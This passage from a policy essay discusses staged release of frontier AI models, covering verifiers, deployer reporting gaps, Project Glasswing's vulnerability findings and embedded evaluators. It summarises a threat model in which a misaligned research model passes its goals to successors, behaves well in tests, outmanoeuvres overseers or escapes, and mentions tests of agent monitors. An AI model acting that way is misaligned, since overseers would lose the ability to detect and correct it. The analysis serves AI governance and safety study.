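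Judging the early users by their track records would discipline them less than the author hopes. As with licensed verifiers, a clean record may only reflect luck. If the early users call a model unsafe and the developer holds it back, nobody finds out whether the warning was justified. The author also treats a fall in bug reports as a sign that a model is becoming safe to release. A fall would show that the early users had repaired the flaws Larch could find in their own systems, but thousands of organisations outside the group would still have flaws in theirs.

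Several changes would make the reports more useful. Every member could answer the same short list of questions, such as how many serious flaws it found, how many it has fixed, and whether the model ever acted outside its instructions. Each could declare its commercial ties to the developer, and all could publish on the same day so that nobody copies the majority. The author suggests rotating the membership to limit unfair advantage, but the critic doubts there are enough trusted organisations for this.

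Deciding on release by majority vote would be a mistake, even after years of good reports. If one hospital group discovers that Larch can disable ventilators, the danger remains even if thirty-nine other partners are satisfied. Early users are valuable because each sees something different, and a vote would discard most of what they observe.

### Where deployers lack information

Brown warned in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) that — 

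depending on how a product is put together — some of the companies selling it will not have the power, access or ability to deal with every risk. Brown had small businesses particularly in mind. A large bank can hire people to attack its own systems, but a rural hospital may have two IT staff, and early access to Larch would give them a list of flaws they have no time to repair. If duties for deployers are the same for both, the hospital will either break the rules or turn down a tool that it badly needs.

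Money can solve some of the skill problem, but deployers also depend on others to tell them when something goes wrong. Meyers and colleagues found a gap here in the AI Act:

| Who learns of a serious incident | Whom it must tell | Whom it need not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | The developer of the underlying model |
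| Provider of a high-risk system | The authorities, normally within 15 days at most | The developer of the underlying model |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Companies that build on the model or use it |
| Developer of a model without systemic risk | Nobody, under the Act's incident rules | Anyone |

Suppose that a company sells a hospital system built on an AI model called Larch, and that Larch wipes some patient records. The hospital tells the company, and the company tells the national authority. Neither has to tell Larch's developer, the only one able to correct the model. If the developer hears of it anyway, it must inform the AI Office, but it doesn't have to inform a bank that may be running the same version that night. If Larch were a smaller model, below the systemic-risk threshold, its developer would have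 no duty to report the incident even if people had died.

The paper predates the amendments of July 2026, which narrow the gap slightly. A company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 can now expect to hear about known failure modes. But that rule covers only some customers, and a list of known failures does not give them immediate notice of new ones.

### Contracts, standard documents and duties to cooperate

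Contracts are the quickest remedy, because a bank can demand notice of incidents before it accepts early access. For high-risk systems, the Act already requires a written agreement between the system's provider and its suppliers, including the supplier of the model, on the information and technical access they will share. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary template terms for these agreements. The templates would help small companies with few lawyers, but a hospital would still have little power to make a developer accept them if the developer's model is in high demand. Meyers and colleagues also expect smaller providers to struggle to get agreements from all their suppliers, since modern software often has dozens.

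Standard documentation would save customers from asking for the same facts one by one. Teichmann recommends model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses, test results, known risks and failures in a common format. The Commission has published a standard form for reporting serious incidents with systemic-risk models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. Customers could receive a version of this form with confidential details removed. These documents go out of date quickly, so the developer would have to send corrections without being asked.

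A right to documents also needs enforcement. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build systems on a model complain if the model's provider breaks the rules, including the duty to supply information. The channel opened a year after that duty began to apply. A complaint may eventually improve a developer's behaviour, but it is too slow to help during a partner stage of a few weeks.

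Meyers and colleagues want a broader duty to cooperate, under which everyone in the supply chain would have to make sure that the others had the information they needed to meet their obligations and resolve incidents. They prefer this to fixed roles, which they expect to become outdated as products combine more models and services. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run large model platforms, were among the research's supporters, and flexible duties would suit them. The proposal is still sensible for unexpected problems, where arguing over roles wastes time, but it is too vague for serious incidents, because each company could assume that another had given the warning.

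A specific rule could require deployers and system providers to report a serious incident to the model's developer within a day or two, and require the developer to warn everyone using the affected version. Cloud platforms could deliver the warning, since they know which accounts use which model. To avoid helping attackers, the first message could list only what customers should switch off, and the technical details could follow after a repair. Software security teams already delay disclosure in this way. Customers who had downloaded a model's weights would be harder to reach, because there may be no list of them.

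## The case against holding models back from the public

People disagree about whether developers, governments, private verifiers or deployers should decide when the public gets a model, but supporters of all four accept that the public may have to wait. Opponents of waiting think it often does more harm than good. While the public waits, a few organisations get a powerful tool and the developer keeps using the model for its own work.

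AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this case in the most detail. It was written when Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from the public for four months, and it describes its conclusions as tentative. Its main recommendation is that nobody should delay a model's public release without also slowing AI development and the use of models inside the company.

### The argument, premise by premise

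The author is mainly worried about an AI system that seizes power, either for itself or for a small group of people. The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer uses a new model internally before the public gets it, including for research on better models.
2. Once a model fully automates that research, its goals determine the goals of its successors. A model that is misaligned (has goals its developers didn't intend) can therefore pass the problem on.
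3. By the time a successor is capable of taking over, a gate on public release will probably fail. The successor might behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, or escape. Thieves might copy it, and competition would push the company to release it anyway.
4. Delaying public release leaves this process untouched. It also widens the gap between the AI that the company has and the AI that everyone else has, so society gets less warning and has less power to respond.
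5. The public also loses the good that the model could do, for example in safety research or in helping people to establish facts and cooperate.

The second premise matters most and has the least evidence. The author illustrates it with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a research model called Agent-4 builds a misaligned successor, but a scenario can't show that real models would pass on their goals. If the premise is wrong, public release remains a useful point of control, and the case against delay rests on the last two steps, which are still serious drawbacks.

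The author accepts that delaying public release probably reduces misuse for weeks or months when a model is the first with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because regular public releases help people understand the risks and let more defenders guard against misuse, and delay reduces both benefits. In the long run the author expects delay to do harm. Developers could try to keep defenders permanently ahead by never releasing their best models, but that would be expensive and require great discipline, and society would be unprepared for a sudden release.

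Attackers probably have a larger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without depriving many defenders of help. The author thinks faster AI research is plausibly the biggest downside of public release, since competitors can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers. Delaying release could also be a first step towards restricting internal use, in which case the author wants supporters of delay to say so openly.

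By this reasoning, Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. But requiring a risk of global catastrophe sets the bar for delaying a release too high, since the risk of a wave of attacks on hospitals could also justify a few weeks' delay.

Bostrom (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. Under many assumptions, the best strategy in his models is to move quickly to the necessary capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The two positions differ less than they seem to if the developer spends the pause studying the system and doesn't use it to build the next one.

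### Who goes without

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, it was expanding access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 200, or roughly one in a thousand of those it expected to need such tools.

The first group also left out important sectors. Propelex (2026) listed central banks, government agencies, healthcare and operators of critical infrastructure as outside the programme. In June, Anthropic added power, water and healthcare organisations, along with members in more than 15 countries. It did not publish the full list, but SecurityWeek, citing the Financial Times, reported that Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had joined. Also in June, the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest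 models. OpenAI complained of a similar problem for its partners abroad during the GPT-5.6 preview.

Restricted access also makes it harder for the public to know how far AI has advanced. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He probably went too far on the first point, because UK AISI had found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. But his complaint about trust is fair, because if Mythos had been public, any researcher could have compared it with a competing model on the same code.

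### The defenders' head start

The case for delaying public release depends on who finds a software flaw first. If defenders do, they can fix it before anyone attacks. Researchers already usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix becomes available, so that users have time to install it. A public model that finds thousands of flaws in a week would give attackers the same list before most of the fixes existed. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, found that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term.

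Giving a few makers of widely used products early access partly addresses the complaint about exclusion, because their fixes can protect far more people than have access to the model. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a rural hospital is safer once it installs the update, even if its staff never use Mythos. Those fixes can't protect the hospital from weaknesses in its own network or in old software that nobody updates.

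### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic launched its early-access programme on 7 April 2026 with *Project Glasswing* (2026). It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and admitted more than 40 other organisations. It offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The programme ran separately until 6 October, when Anthropic merged it into a permanent system with three levels of access for vetted security users. By then the public could use newer models with restrictions on cyber work.

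In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with a weaker Claude model in an earlier version.

By October the totals were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), these figures came from only 33 organisations. Including Anthropic's own findings, the total was about 135,000 flaws, with just over 9,300 patches. That is a ratio of about 7%, but the share of flaws repaired may be higher because one patch can repair several. Outsiders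 can't check this because the partners' records are private.

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, left a better public record. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved some of the first totals, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Open-source scans | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
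| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch also rose, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Anthropic believes it misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them.

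By May, six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 possible flaws that Claude rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% were real and that 62% were as serious as claimed. Anthropic also published the results itself, so this is useful evidence but not a fully independent test.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, has been the most persistent outside observer. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Garrity also found that Anthropic reported 629 fixed flaws on its dashboard but marked only 217 as fixed in its detailed ledger. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419.

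Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws but, contrary to Garrity's argument, this doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. A successful head start would also produce few attacks, because defenders would repair the flaws before criminals learned of them. Garrity's criticism of the repair rate is much stronger, as is the evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw. One project can't establish the overall error rate, but maintainers have to spend time on every false report.

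Glasswing gave some defenders a head start, and Mozilla's repairs are the clearest example. But for open-source software as a whole, the programme found flaws much faster than people could repair them.

### How long a head start is worth

Withholding a model for longer helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more open-source flaws but learned of only about 530 more patches. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic was also short of people, and by October it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. In June, VulnCheck estimated that clearing the original backlog at the pace up to then would take about 2.4 years, which is far longer than any developer is likely to withhold a model.

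More money for maintainers would probably have achieved more than extra months of secrecy. Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in model credits as it donated to open-source security. Partners can use the credits to write patches, but somebody still has to check that each patch works and doesn't break anything else. Public models can also speed up repairs. Anthropic reported that its business customers used one, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't need Mythos, although they were fixing their own code, which is easier than persuading a volunteer to fix someone else's.

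Leaks can end the head start early. Propelex reported that some users of the chat service Discord had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, but gave too little detail to judge how serious this was. A developer can't recall stolen weights the way it can close a stolen account. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that a model too dangerous to release may still leak or be stolen, and that governments should therefore define some systems as too risky to build. That would avoid the problem for the most dangerous models, but someone would have to predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

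Even without a leak, competitors catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. Four months after Glasswing's launch was early August. This general estimate doesn't show when an open model will match Mythos at hacking, but it makes a six-month head start look optimistic. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could find unknown flaws in Chrome, less than five months after Glasswing began.

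Suppose the developer of Larch, the hypothetical hacking model, plans to withhold it for six months and an equally capable open model appears after four. The last two months would protect almost nobody, while small defenders would still be without Larch. Flaws found in the fourth month also could not go through the usual 90 days of secrecy in the two months left.

### The model inside the company

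A developer can withhold a model from the public and still use it every day. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, six weeks before it announced Glasswing. The attack on Hugging Face in July also involved unreleased OpenAI models, so restricting public release could not have prevented it.

Internal use can be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give their own staff versions of a model that comply with any request. Companies may also let the model change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Employees are easier to identify than anonymous customers, but fewer outsiders can notice when something goes wrong during internal use.

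AI Futures Notes would prefer that companies publicly release models that can automate most AI research before using them for that research. This would close the gap in access between the company and the public, but it would be a bad rule for Larch, because criminals would get the model before any bank had repaired its systems. A better rule would restrict internal use in much the same way as public release. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules. The pause slowed the company as well as its customers, which is what AI Futures Notes calls for.

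### What the law requires before release

Many AI laws apply mainly when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper reviewed four important laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026 and found that all of them left gaps for internal use:

| Law or bill | Duties for internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably apply when a company builds a model into a system for its own use; include managing risks and reporting serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
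| California's SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risks from internal use, send the state confidential summaries every quarter, report incidents within 15 days | The state has no independent way to check the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, plus registration and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents | Registration identifies developers but not their internal models |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Give officials code, training data and weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment covers only release outside the company |

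The EU's position on models that companies use internally depends on a fairly indirect reading of its AI Act. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. One of its recitals, which explain how to interpret the law, partly fills this gap by treating a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system in use. Kwon and Casper, drawing on work by Matteo Pistillo, think this would cover most models that companies use internally, but they also conclude that regulators would mainly receive a general safety framework for such models. These conclusions seem to conflict, because a model that counts as on the market should arguably need a full report too.

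California's law was the strongest American measure in force in 2026, and New York's takes effect at the start of 2027. Both laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Both also let developers decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. A company could assess a model in January, train it further every day in February and have a much more capable model by March without ever making a change it considered significant.

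The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed verifier examine safeguards for internal use, but it is still a bill. The June executive order does not require companies to submit a model before using it internally.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, such as important work for the company, or on whether it has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. Permissions would be a good place to start because a company can record the day it first lets a model start a training run or change production code, whereas "extensive use" is hard to date. A regulator could require a risk assessment before that day and inspect the records afterwards.

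### Evidence that would justify a wait

The number of flaws found doesn't settle whether a waiting period was worth its cost. Developers and partners would need to collect several other kinds of evidence, starting before the wait:

- the dates when each flaw was found, reported and repaired, and when most users had installed the repair
- the results of running the withheld model and the best public models on the same code, since delay protects little if public models already find most of the same flaws
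- how often outsiders discover the same flaws independently, and how soon
- attacks after public release, compared between software that partners had repaired and similar software that they had not
- attacks suffered by organisations that had asked for access and been refused, where the model could have helped to prevent them
- how much the developer used the model internally during the wait, especially to build its successor

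Some of this evidence would be hard to interpret. Organisations that get early access tend to have better security already, so they might suffer fewer attacks anyway. Anthropic could reduce this problem by admitting equally qualified applicants in random order and comparing how quickly the earlier and later groups repaired their software. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, which might mean that others were quickly finding the same flaws, or only that Anthropic had sorted its records.

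Before a wait begins, a developer could also publish the conditions for ending it. For Larch, it might promise to decide after eight weeks, and to extend the wait only while partners were still fixing serious flaws at a reasonable rate and no open model could find most of those flaws. If such a model appeared in week ten, the developer would have to widen access or explain whom a longer wait would protect.

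## Why verification by several bodies takes long, and how it can start earlier

How long the public waits for a model depends partly on how the verifiers organise their work. A government tester, a private verifier and forty partners could each finish within a month and still need two and a half months between them if each waited for the one before. A queue, a missing standard or a dispute about access can add months more. These delays call for different remedies:

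| Cause of delay | What happens | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in sequence | Each body starts only when the previous one has finished | Run checks at the same time, and start on early versions of the model |
| Queues | The verifier is busy with another company's model | Fund more testers, accredit them in advance, and recognise foreign tests |
| Missing standards or access | Nobody has settled what to test or what the tester may see | Agree on tests and access before the model exists, and embed evaluators in the company |
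| Long tests | The work itself takes weeks or months | Begin during training, share test tools, and reuse results for similar models |

AI agents have made testing take longer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step.

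### An invented schedule

Suppose that the developer of Larch, the invented hacking model, needs 30 days for its own tests. The government testers also need 30, a private verifier 25 and the trusted partners 21. Ordinary deployers then need 14 days to check Larch in their own systems. The table gives the days on which each check would start and finish under three arrangements:

| Check | One after another | Government and private checks in parallel | Early start |
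|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0–30 | 0–30 | 0–30 |
| Government | 30–60 | 30–60 | 15–45 |
| Private verifier | 60–85 | 30–55 | 15–40 |
| Trusted partners | 85–106 | 60–81 | 45–66 |
| Deployers | 106–120 | 81–95 | 45–59 |
| **Total** | **120 days** | **95 days** | **66 days** |

Verification can finish 54 days sooner without anyone working faster. Running the government and private checks at the same time saves 25 days, starting both on day 15 saves another 15, and letting deployers test during the partner stage saves the last 14.

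Under the early start, speeding up only one body helps little. The release date wouldn't change if the private verifier finished a week sooner, because the partners would still be waiting for the government. If the government finished a week sooner, Larch would come out only five days earlier, because the partners would then be waiting for the private verifier.

These periods are long for the industry. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each model, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. If its competitors didn't have to wait, a developer that waited 120 days would probably lose its lead before it sold anything. Even 66 days is longer than seven weeks, and the whole process would still take 51 days if the outside checks started on day 0.

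But the developer would spend the first 30 days on its own tests anyway, so the other bodies add 90 days if they work in sequence, 65 if they work in parallel and 36 if they start early. A delay of 36 days is tolerable for a model that could help criminals break into hospitals, though a leading developer would still lose a good part of its lead. If every developer faced the same delay, none would lose its place to a competitor that skipped the checks.

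Starting early also has a drawback, because the testers begin on a version that the public will never use. Developers have already tried early testing. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. In Larch's case, the government testers would have 15 days left when they received the final version. They should spend the first half of their time setting up equipment and learning what Larch can do, and leave most safeguard tests for the second half, since developers often adjust filters until shortly before a launch.

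Repeated work will use up some of the time saved. If the testers get past Larch's filters on day 40, and the developer then needs a week to repair them and the testers need ten days to try again, the partner stage can't start until day 57. That delays the release from day 66 to day 78, which is still earlier than day 95.

Testing by deployers during the partner stage is harder to arrange, because they would need access to Larch before its public release, and adding hundreds of organisations would mean the first stage was no longer narrow. The forty partners can count the checks they run during this stage as their deployer testing. Other deployers could use the three weeks to build test copies of their systems and practise on an older model, which would shorten their checks once they get Larch.

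### Queues at scarce verifiers

The schedule assumes that every verifier is free on the day it is needed. A verifier that also tests other companies' models may not be. The simplest mathematical model of a queue with a single server, known as M/M/1, gives the average wait before a review begins:

average wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

The load is the share of time that the verifier is busy. If a review takes three weeks on average, the wait before a new model's review starts is three weeks at 50% load, twelve weeks at 80% and twenty-seven at 90%. The wait grows steeply because a verifier with little spare time (1 − load) takes very long to clear the backlog from one slow review.

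The formula rests on several assumptions:

- One team reviews one model at a time, in order of arrival.
- Models arrive at random, and one company's launch doesn't affect another's.
- The length of a review varies at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones.
- No developer gives up and leaves the queue.
- The verifier can keep up on average, and the queue has existed long enough to settle into a steady pattern.

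Real launches depart from these assumptions in ways that can shorten or lengthen the waits. Developers that book a review months ahead spread out the arrivals, while those that rush to answer a competitor's launch bunch them together. If every review took exactly three weeks, the average waits would halve, to a week and a half at 50% load and six weeks at 80%. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but waits rise steeply at high load under most realistic assumptions.

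A single team that needs three weeks for each review can do about 17 a year. Nine models a year keep it busy about half the time, and fourteen keep it busy about 80% of the time. Those five extra models make the average wait roughly four times as long, raising it to twelve weeks. If a second team joined the same queue, the wait would fall to about four days, and each team would be idle 60% of the time. A verifier needs idle time to start work on a new model quickly, although a finance ministry would be tempted to cut one of the teams.

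Rules that protect trade secrets can lengthen queues as well. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* describes talks in October 2026 between AI companies and outside evaluators. One measure they discussed would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Suppose two teams are each busy 80% of the time. The average wait is just over five weeks if they share their customers, but twelve weeks if each team can serve only its own.

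The drawback would be smaller if the rule applied to individual evaluators, leaving their employers free to serve other companies. Anthropic has chosen a similar arrangement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the METR team inside Anthropic does not share its work with METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

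### What CAISI and UK AISI can handle

CAISI, the US government's tester, has done a lot with very little money. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its $10 million a year would pay for about 50 specialists at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, according to its list of publications, although that money will also pay for other work, such as investigating AI incidents.

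UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year, according to the Associated Press's comparison, and reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models in two years. An assessment can be a few days of standard questions or several weeks of attempts to break a model's safeguards, so CAISI's larger total of assessments doesn't mean that it gets eight times as much from each dollar. Budgets are a better guide than these totals to how many long tests each body could run at once.

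Turnover among directors may also slow CAISI down. Collin Burns lost the job in April, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Arvind Raman became acting director while also running CAISI's parent institute, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Testers can work without a permanent director, but hiring and new access agreements usually need someone with the authority to sign.

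In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally. The decision probably slows other verifiers, because a private firm or a foreign institute can't build on unpublished results and has to spend time finding out the same things itself.

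### Two European delays

A shortage of verifiers can delay certification across a whole industry, as it did for medical devices in the EU. A stricter regulation took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace their old certificates, and the notified bodies that issue certificates had to qualify again before they could apply the new rules. By October 2022 these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's proposal of January 2023 to extend the deadline. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, by which time more than 20,000 old certificates would have expired.

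The EU then gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 to get new certificates for the riskiest devices, and until the end of 2028 for the others. This was sensible, since hospitals would otherwise have lost devices that had worked safely for years. Such an extension would be a much worse remedy for AI models, because a new frontier model has no record of safe use to justify keeping it on the market while its developer waits for a certificate.

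The AI Act's delay had more to do with the lack of finished technical standards for companies to assess their systems against. Its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027. Amendments in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For most of the first group, the company that builds the system assesses it without a notified body, so a queue for those bodies can't explain the postponement.

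Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, found that standards and guidelines were progressing slowly and that many member states were late in setting up enforcement authorities. Interviewees also complained about the limited capacity of notified bodies, which mainly affects AI inside products that need outside certification. The study draws on 15 interviews and a workshop, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often.

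Neither European delay held up the release of a frontier model, because the AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. But a law on staged release could face both delays at once. If Congress required every covered model to pass an outside check before verifiers existed or anyone had agreed on what counted as passing, it would soon have to choose between blocking releases and suspending the law.

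### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who have standing access inside a developer, could reduce two of the delays. They would already have their passwords, equipment and contacts when the developer finished a model, and they could start long tests during training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

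Anthropic was quicker to act. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six-person team has office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

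Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access and freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It may get more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

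OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors have separate and fairly narrow tasks:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Length, where announced |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | — |
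| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, then perhaps eight more in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — |

The assessors can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to interview employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected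 to deepen the work over time.

OpenAI's reply is fair for a first attempt, but its arrangement saves less time than Anthropic's. An evaluator who finds an unfamiliar system has to ask permission before questioning the engineer who built it. A short pilot also ends just as the evaluators have become familiar with the systems. Each new scope then has to be negotiated. Zvi reports that METR and OpenAI had agreed only provisionally on a further, broader assessment and still had to settle its scope.

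Those negotiations can take as long as the tests. Anthropic's announcement about METR came 33 days after Amodei's promise, and OpenAI's came 65 days after Altman's, nearly as long as Larch's shortest schedule. According to Reuters' sources, as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve full reports. A developer whose agreement lasts for years faces this delay only once, instead of with each new model.

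METR's publication dates also suggest that a short test of one model can inform a release decision, while a thorough review of the company's reasoning comes too late for that model. The review can still influence the next one. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. Its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, when Opus 5.5 had already been on sale for weeks.

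Apollo's four months of work show the same difficulty. No developer would hold a model for that long after its own tests, and the work wouldn't fit in a 30-day review. It makes more sense for evaluators to run such assessments continuously and report what they know so far at each gate. Shorter assessments can also be productive. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each lent one employee to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and the pair found several new weaknesses in three weeks.

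Access also gives reviewers more material than a few people can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He was commenting from outside, but the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face supports his point. The three outside researchers had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

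AI tools will probably get better at this work, and they may already be good enough to choose which documents a person should read first. Using them instead of hiring more staff is risky, because the verifier has to check their conclusions and may be using a model from the company under review.

Large consultancies are the obvious source of more staff, but they often have other business with the developers. Anthropic named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. They are right about the conflict of interest, but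 their rule would exclude several of the firms that could supply people fastest. Accenture could reasonably help build and run tests while an evaluator without such ties judges the results.

### Accreditation and shared tests

A developer could save weeks if a public body had already checked a verifier's skills, security and finances. Without such accreditation, each developer has to investigate each verifier separately. Anthropic has a private version of accreditation, a tier system in which evaluators can earn more access through good work, but their standing counts only at Anthropic, and the company decides who moves up.

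Accreditation has to begin early or it adds a delay of its own, as the notified bodies found when they had to qualify again. The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first IVO is licensed. That one IVO might then have to serve every covered developer, which would make waits very long. It would be better to start the year once the licensed IVOs have enough staff to serve all the covered developers. The government could also give provisional licences to bodies such as METR that have tested frontier models for years.

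Shared test tools reduce the work that each verifier has to do from scratch. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI made with CAISI. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale has used it to test about 30 models. The partners announced their agreement in February 2025 and released the benchmark about 20 months later, in October 2026. Once such a test exists, a verifier can run it on a new model quickly, but nobody could build one within a 30-day review.

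Scale's head of policy said that it was important to keep the questions secret, because models learn tests that circulate widely. That limits sharing to verifiers who can protect the questions. Also, if CAISI, a private verifier and a bank all use the same test, they will all miss the same problems, and three passes will look like stronger evidence than they are. Each should use the common test to compare results, and spend some of the time saved on tests of its own.

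### Reusing results and recognising foreign tests

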